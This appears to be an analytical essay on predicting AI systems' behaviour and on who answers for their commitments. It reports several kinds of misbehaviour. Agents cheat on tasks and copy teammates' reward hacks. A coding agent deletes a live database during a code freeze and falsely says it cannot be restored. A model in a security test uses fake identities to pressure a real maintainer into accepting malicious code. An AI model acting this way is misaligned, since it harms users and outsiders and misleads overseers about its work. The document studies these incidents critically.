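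Llama did badly in mixed groups. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents gained an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents gained 2.62. We would expect these payoffs if the Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one about half the time. Shi and colleagues think that Llama treated the other agents' announcements as binding and adjusted its own order to match. If so, it was relying on the rationality assumption, that others generally do what they ought to, and it did badly for all ten rounds as a result.

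No one outside these games had anything at stake. The prompts instructed the agents to maximise their own outcome and stated that their final choice was private. The agents' announcements may be closer to bluffs in poker than to promises, and a poker bluff wrongs no one because every player knows that bluffing is allowed. The results can't show how a model will behave when it is instructed to help a customer who has given it her card details. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates of deception in deployed systems.

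### Stated values and later choices

Saying what matters to you is also a commitment, though a less definite one than a promise. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared GPT-4o's and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated rankings of 16 values with the rankings implied by their choices in dilemmas. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but their choices implied that it came first. The correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if they matched and −1 if one reversed the other, was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With only 16 values, neither figure is clearly different from zero, so we should treat the stated rankings as uninformative about the models' choices, and not take the negative correlations as evidence that the choices reverse them.

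The models' choices were more consistent than their statements about their values. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude scored 0.76 for its choices in different contexts and 0.55 for its answers to five versions of the question about its values. GPT-4o scored 0.69 for choices and 0.63 for answers. The mismatch between choices and statements is therefore mostly systematic, and someone predicting the models' behavior would do better to ignore their stated values and attribute to them the values their choices revealed.

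A model that ranks privacy 14th hasn't promised to give it up in any particular case, so the scorekeeper has less basis for judging whether the model kept a commitment. If the ranking changes with the wording of the question, it is also unclear which ranking to hold the model to. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the method of asking affects the gap between models' stated and revealed preferences.

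*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the general principles that models state with the choices they make in detailed scenarios, and Freedman and Toni report that it found substantial divergence. Economists have long found similar gaps in people, whose stated preferences often reflect ideals or what is socially acceptable. Such a gap therefore doesn't rule out a model having values or commitments.

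Sometimes a model may not have noticed that a value was at stake. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) gave models everyday dilemmas in two versions, one of which named the values behind each option. In the Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, larger models were typically more likely to make the same choice in both versions. When a model changes its choice, a predictor can attribute the original choice to an oversight, as the shop's engineer might if the chatbot stopped charging early once it had more time to reason.

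### Models' forecasts of their own conduct

Researchers can also ask a model what it would do, then put it in that situation. In one test from *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a model read two situations and said in which one it would be more likely to take a certain action. In another, it read the exact test it would face, including any tools and any later objection from the user, and predicted its own result.

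The study concludes that language models' statements about themselves are generic. A generic forecast may be roughly right about models as a whole, but the shop can't use it to learn how its chatbot differs from others. The forecasts' errors should then be systematic, and largest where a model behaves least like the rest.

In the study, researchers also forecast the model's behavior without relying on its description of itself. They ran the model through 25 scripts for similar situations, twice each, and another model counted how often the first model took the action. The engineer did something similar with 100 reruns. Fifty runs give only a rough estimate, since a true rate of 30% could easily produce an observed rate anywhere from about 17% to 43%.

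Anscombe distinguished estimates from intentions. The prompts asked for an estimate of how the model would *actually* behave, so a model that wrongly forecasts its own conduct has made a mistake but hasn't broken a promise. A bet that goes against a model's stated confidence isn't a broken promise either. The model is still committed to its forecast as a claim, and a run of bad forecasts would weaken its entitlement to make more.

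### An object that nothing has fixed

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Shanahan and his colleagues, describes a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot claims to have thought of an object but may name a different one if the user regenerates its final reply. They compare this to a superposition of all the objects that fit the answers so far, with each new answer ruling some out. They write that the chatbot never "commits" to one object, meaning that nothing settles which object it is. In the scorekeeper's sense, however, the chatbot is committed to having chosen an object before the first question, to answering truthfully about it and to naming it at the end.

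A user who plays only once can't tell whether the chatbot chose an object and named it correctly. Suppose its answers fit both a teapot and a kettle, and it names the teapot. Everything it has told her is consistent. If she regenerates that reply and gets the kettle, she learns that the chatbot named the wrong object in at least one reply or had never chosen one. She learns this by rerunning the conversation, which is normally a method for predicting what a model will say.

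In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a model picks a secret word from a fixed list and loses as soon as one of its answers contradicts an earlier one. The simulated user sometimes asks questions whose answers it already knows, to catch contradictions. But because the game tests only for contradictions, a model that never picked a word could still win by giving consistent answers. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a classroom exercise, compares it to the physicist John Wheeler's "surprise" version of Twenty Questions, in which the object emerges only from the questions and answers.

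Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested whether a model hosting a game of Hangman had really fixed its secret word. The model had to choose a word and show where each correctly guessed letter belonged. Partway through, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked for the word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word that fitted the letters so far. A host with a fixed secret would confirm the word it had revealed and reject the rest. A model could fail, for example, by confirming several words or denying the one it had revealed. Standard chat models of every size failed, as did models with add-on memory systems that store facts and retrieve them later.

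A model that reasons before answering may choose a word in its hidden reasoning, but standard chat software discards that reasoning before the next turn. When Baldelli and colleagues gave models private notes that persisted between turns, the models' answers again matched a fixed secret.

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model without such notes can't play properly. Suppose the letters so far fit both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses T. The host should answer yes if its word is "cat" and no if it is "car". But a model with only the conversation to go on receives the same text in both cases, so it can't be sure of answering correctly in each.

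This argument assumes that the secret could have been either word. A model that always chose "cat" after the same opening could work out the same word again at every turn and answer correctly. The rhyming experiment with "rabbit" showed that a model can choose a word before writing it. The branching test is therefore better evidence than the proof is that chat models don't keep a secret word in practice.

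In twenty questions, the engineer could confidently forecast that the chatbot will finally name an object that fits its earlier answers, but could only estimate how often it would name each object. This may not matter much in a party game, but Baldelli and colleagues also had models play a patient with a hidden illness, as practice for medical students. A student could reach a diagnosis that fits every symptom and still be told it is wrong, because the chatbot settled on an illness only when the student guessed.

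*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) finds the same problem in Bulls and Cows, a game in which the host scores guesses at a secret number. It proposes a fix with three stages, called commit, score and reveal. In cryptography, committing to a number usually means publishing a scrambled version of it that others can later check against the number. With a scheme like that, a player wouldn't need to rerun the game to catch the host changing its number.

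### Rules that come with a task

Agents often work under rules they never promised to follow. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

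OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A scorekeeper would attribute the same commitments to both if the same rules bind every model, but a predictor would expect Flash to cheat far more often.

These rules are weaker evidence of a commitment than an explicit promise. Employees are bound by workplace rules partly because they agreed to take the job, whereas an agent may have only started the task. Gray Swan also counts it as cheating when an agent reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal, which can happen without breaking any stated rule.

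The averages also don't show whether the cheating was systematic. A model that always cheated in the same 16 scenarios and never in the other nine would score 64%, and anyone who knew the scenario could predict what it would do. A model with a 64% chance of cheating in every scenario would get the same score, but its behaviour would be much harder to predict. The five repeated runs could help tell these cases apart.

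A clearer rule can make models more likely to comply without guaranteeing that they will. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three versions of the prompt. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest version, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But four models cheated more when told not to. The 1,518 runs include only one for each combination of model, task and prompt, so they can't show whether a model that cheated once would cheat again on the same task.

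Some agents recognise a rule in their reasoning before they break it, which is closer to acknowledging a commitment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, an article in The Decoder, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in AISI's tests and then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview also recognised the rules, but treated its own actions as acceptable exceptions. A scorekeeper could fault GPT-5.6 Sol by its own account of the rules, but would first have to decide whether the rules allow exceptions before faulting Claude. A predictor would want to know whether Claude makes the same exceptions each time.

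Seeing other agents cheat can also make an agent more likely to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents could see no earlier work and the prompt told them that anything passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Whether they broke a rule is debatable, since the prompt could be read as permission. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

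This looks systematic. A desire to do what teammates do fits these results better than a belief that cheating was allowed, because most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", which should have given them the opposite belief. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An engineer who had tested only agents without cheating neighbours would have greatly underestimated cheating among the rest.

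## Incidents and legal disputes over what a system said and did

When a chatbot misleads a customer, a coding agent destroys someone's data, or a test goes wrong and affects outsiders, people have to decide who should put things right. Researchers who count how often an agent breaks a rule rarely have to make that decision. Documented cases can show whether people hold someone to what a system said when they can't predict the system, and whether they predict a system without holding it to anything. They can't show how often systems go wrong, because a chatbot's commitments seldom reach a tribunal or a newspaper when they are kept.

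### An airline's chatbot and a refund

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. The reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it gave no such reductions once a trip was over.

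Moffatt bought full-price tickets to Toronto and back, then applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February an Air Canada employee admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides couldn't agree on a refund, so Moffatt went to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable argument. In his view the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. The airline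 also pointed out that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. Rivers saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had shown all of this and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

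Nobody in the case tried to predict what the chatbot would say. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of system it was, and *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, notes that it may not have used artificial intelligence. Rivers didn't ask whether the chatbot believed what it told Moffatt, or how many other customers had received the same answer.

A forecast of the chatbot's behaviour could still have mattered to the airline's defence. If the airline had tested the chatbot and found that it almost always stated the refund policy correctly, the airline could have argued that it had taken reasonable care, much as a speaker's good record supports their entitlement to make a promise.

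Rivers enforced a duty to take care that information was accurate, not a duty to keep a promise. Damages for breaching that duty aim to put people where they would have been without the false statement, and Rivers accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute if the full fare had been the only option. But he calculated the loss as the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare, which left Moffatt close to where they would have been if the chatbot's statement had been true.

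Other tribunals don't have to follow the decision. Business Law Today points out that it didn't come from a court. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) described it to colleagues as a low-level ruling with a rather superficial analysis. He expected it to be the first of many similar cases.

### A coding agent and a code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He had also declared a freeze on all changes. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted his live database of business contacts.

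Lemkin asked the agent whether it had really done this without permission during a freeze. Its reply included the phrase "catastrophic failure on my part", which Nolan (2025) used in the headline of *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*. In screenshots that Lemkin posted, described by SFist (2025), the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and disregarded an instruction to show him all proposed changes first. Most of what is known about the case comes from Lemkin's posts.

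The agent's replies come closer to acknowledging a commitment than anything Gray Swan asked of the agents in its cheating tests. The agent restated the rule and accepted that the rule applied and that it had broken it. But it wrote this after the deletion, in reply to an accusation, and a language model is likely to follow an accusation with an apology whatever came before. The screenshots are therefore weak evidence that the agent had taken the freeze into account when it acted. A scorekeeper can find fault without them, since Lemkin had given the instructions clearly and the agent had gone on working for him.

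The agent's statement that it "panicked" suggests that it behaves worse under pressure, for instance after an unexpected error. A predictor could test this by rerunning the session from just before the deletion, with and without the error. Without such a test, her only evidence is the agent's own account, and models' accounts of what drove their choices are often unreliable.

The agent also told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described how to return a project and its database to an earlier state, and *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that the company recovered the data. So besides breaking an instruction, the agent had made a claim it had no right to make. Lemkin seems to have believed the claim, though by then he had plenty of reason for doubt. Tom's Hardware lists his earlier complaints about the agent, including "lies,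 code overwrites, and making up fake data", but adds that he still seemed positive about it at the end of the eighth day.

After the deletion, Lemkin wrote that he understood Replit was "a tool, with flaws like every tool". In the same post he asked how anyone could use it for a live product "if it ignores all orders". People don't usually give orders to tools or complain that tools ignore them, but his question was still about prediction, because he wanted to know whether he could rely on the agent in future.

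The freeze offered little reassurance on that question, because it was an instruction and not a lock, and the agent could still delete the database. Nobody expected the agent to repair the damage. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company dealt with the data.

### A security test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of several models by asking them to retrieve protected data from a small network it had built. AISI ran the task 122 times and found that in ten runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project, then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm.

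The testers had in effect made a wrong forecast. They hadn't told the models to avoid this sort of conduct because, according to a statement quoted in Cyber Daily, "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training. They were relying on the rationality assumption. They had also given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the instructions also mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. This made it very hard, perhaps impossible, to succeed within the rules.

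Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August the institute's researchers didn't yet know to what extent the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario". Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". If it took them for characters in an exercise, the attack would resemble the shop chatbot's early charges, which made sense if the chatbot believed the customer had confirmed.

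Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation for the institute by replaying the incident in a simulation. In long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, each indicating either that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would be harmful and outside the limits of the task. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every replay.

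If the attack had depended on a belief that the maintainer was fictional, evidence against that belief should have made attacks rarer. Instead, the evidence changed what the model said when asked but didn't change its behaviour. Someone trying to predict the model can conclude that its answers don't reflect the belief it acts on, or that the belief didn't cause the attack. Either way, she would predict it better by attributing to it a strong desire to finish the task.

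Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", which means reaching whatever conclusion allows the task to continue. Their best evidence is that all 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument they identified in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A careless reasoner would sometimes have argued badly for the opposite conclusion. Motivated reasoning can't fully explain the attacks, though, because only 11% to 57% of the replays with an attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

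An explicit ban had much more effect than facts about the victim did. When the researchers also added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays. They find even this result worrying, but note that such a rule would normally appear in the system prompt or the user's message, not in a summary.

The scorekeeper should be careful with the mismatch between what Mythos 5 said and what it did, because the researchers questioned the model in one branch of the replay and let it act in another. The instance that attacked had never said that attacking was wrong. It could still be at fault, because the duty not to deceive and attack a stranger applies even to an instance that never acknowledged it.

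Other models besides Mythos 5 showed this mismatch. Six of the seven models in the comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm a real person. When they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three of them. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it also showed more awareness that it might be in a test, so the institute can't say how it would behave if it didn't suspect one.

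### What the investigators explained and what they condemned

Anthropic published its own account on the same day. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of its 43 runs. Anthropic also replayed the most serious run many times, and the results at first seem to contradict the institute's. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started early in the run, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The figure fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's existing reasoning.

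Once the attack was under way, such edits made little difference. Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of those later replays, and in 5% when the transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that "momentum" had built up. This would fit the institute's results, since its replays started when the model was about to submit the malicious code. But timing may not explain the whole difference, because Anthropic's early edit changed the model's own apparent thoughts, while the institute added information to a summary.

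Anyone predicting a system's behavior should say where the forecast starts. The 83% comes from replays of a single run known to have ended in an attack, while the 9 in 43 covers every run of the task, most of which stayed within the limits. Neither is an estimate for ordinary use, where safeguards would be on and the task would normally have a permitted solution.

Both organisations also passed judgement on the model, and their statements mix explanation with blame.

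| Statement | Source | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| It was unclear how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario". | AISI, in August | Looks for a belief that would explain the attack |
| The attack had "momentum". | Anthropic | Predicts that the model will rarely stop once it has begun |
| Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". | Järviniemi and colleagues | Explains the attack by a motive, and faults the reasoning |
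| The conduct was "a severe form of dishonesty". | Anthropic | Finds fault, but assumes something about what the model believed |
| The model's actions were "unsanctioned". | Both | Finds fault, whatever the model believed |
| The design of the test partly enabled the behaviour. | AISI | Explains the attack, and accepts some responsibility for it |

The charge of dishonesty is the hardest to assess. Dishonesty is deliberate, so the charge implies that Mythos 5 knew it was misleading someone. It had written to the maintainers as though it were a human user, then used a second false identity to vouch for its own code. But if it believed the maintainers were characters in an exercise, its messages were more like bluffs in a game. Anthropic can answer that the model didn't believe this, or that it had no right to believe it. The institute's evidence of one-sided arguments supports the second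 answer. A person who talks himself into believing that his victim isn't real is hardly less to blame.

Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 had overstepped its limits somewhat less severely than in an incident the company disclosed in September, partly because the model had first tried to solve the task within the rules and the faulty instructions had made that very difficult. These facts could help predict when a model will overstep, but Anthropic used them here to decide how much to blame Mythos 5.

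The word "alignment" covers both predicting a model's behavior and holding it to commitments. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines it as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", which includes respecting the limits it has been given. We establish reliability by forecasting behavior and counting outcomes. We can judge whether a model respected its limits only if someone has stated them, and in this test nobody had clearly stated that outsiders were off limits.

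### Who owes what a chatbot promises

Organizations, rather than the systems, had to make amends for what these systems did. Air Canada paid Moffatt, Replit dealt with Lemkin's data, and the institute tightened the security and monitoring of its tests. The forecasts, however, were about the systems. A person who says that a refund is due may therefore be talking about a company, while a person who says that the chatbot will probably give the wrong answer again may be talking about a model or an instance.

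This resolves some apparent conflicts. If Air Canada corrected its chatbot, every sensible forecast about the next customer would change, but the airline would still owe Moffatt the money. A company can also keep a commitment it made through an unreliable chatbot. Suppose the invented shop refunds every early charge within the hour. The engineer would still expect an early charge in 7% of reruns, but the customer could be almost certain of getting her money back. She would still have a complaint against the shop about the charge itself.

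Several organisations may have to answer for the same conduct. The Berlin research institute HIIG lists those who trained the model, those who deployed the agent and those who designed the setting in which it spoke. In the security test, Anthropic had trained Mythos 5, and the AI Security Institute had deployed it and designed the setting. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who emphasised a failure to monitor the tests. The software maintainer could reasonably complain to both organisations, regardless of which was better at predicting the model.

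Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that assigning a chatbot's commitments to a company leaves a gap where nobody is responsible, not just uncertainty about who is. He imagines a household assistant called Alexa 2.0 that finds a lasagne recipe for a dinner party. The user objects that the recipe serves two and that she is vegan, and the assistant promises to find a better one. We can describe this exchange only in words we use for people, such as "promise". A promise is owed to a particular person, who can complain about a breach in a way that nobody else can. But the manufacturer never promised her a recipe, and the assistant doesn't seem to be something she can hold to account.

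Several philosophers try to fill the gap by treating the chatbot as a proxy for its owner. Löhr replies that we can't make sense of our conversations with a chatbot unless we attribute the commitments to the chatbot itself. We can then either deny that chatbots really speak, which leaves us without words for what they do, or broaden our idea of responsibility to cover them, which he prefers.

The tribunal's reasoning in Moffatt's case suggests the best reply. Rivers found that Air Canada owed a duty to Moffatt in particular because it was selling Moffatt a service, so the duty was just as personal when the airline bore it. Löhr accepts that a new law can bridge a gap, but thinks this only confirms that the gap existed. Rivers didn't need a new law, since companies already had to take reasonable care over what they told customers.

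We can also attribute a promise to the chatbot and still hold the company to it. When a human shop assistant promises delivery by Friday, the customer attributes the promise to the assistant and expects the shop to honour it. She can likewise use a chatbot's sentences to work out what has been promised and take any complaint to the shop. In the lasagne case, the user can just tell the assistant to try again.

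But this reply doesn't close the gap completely. If Air Canada had tested its chatbot very carefully and the chatbot had still misled Moffatt, the airline might not have been negligent. Under the rule Rivers applied, nobody would then have had to answer for the false statement Moffatt relied on. A company could remove this risk for its customers by declaring that it will honour whatever its chatbot promises. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI through this kind of speech act. The shop would want a forecast from the engineer before making such a declaration, because it would be binding itself to promises its chatbot hadn't made yet.
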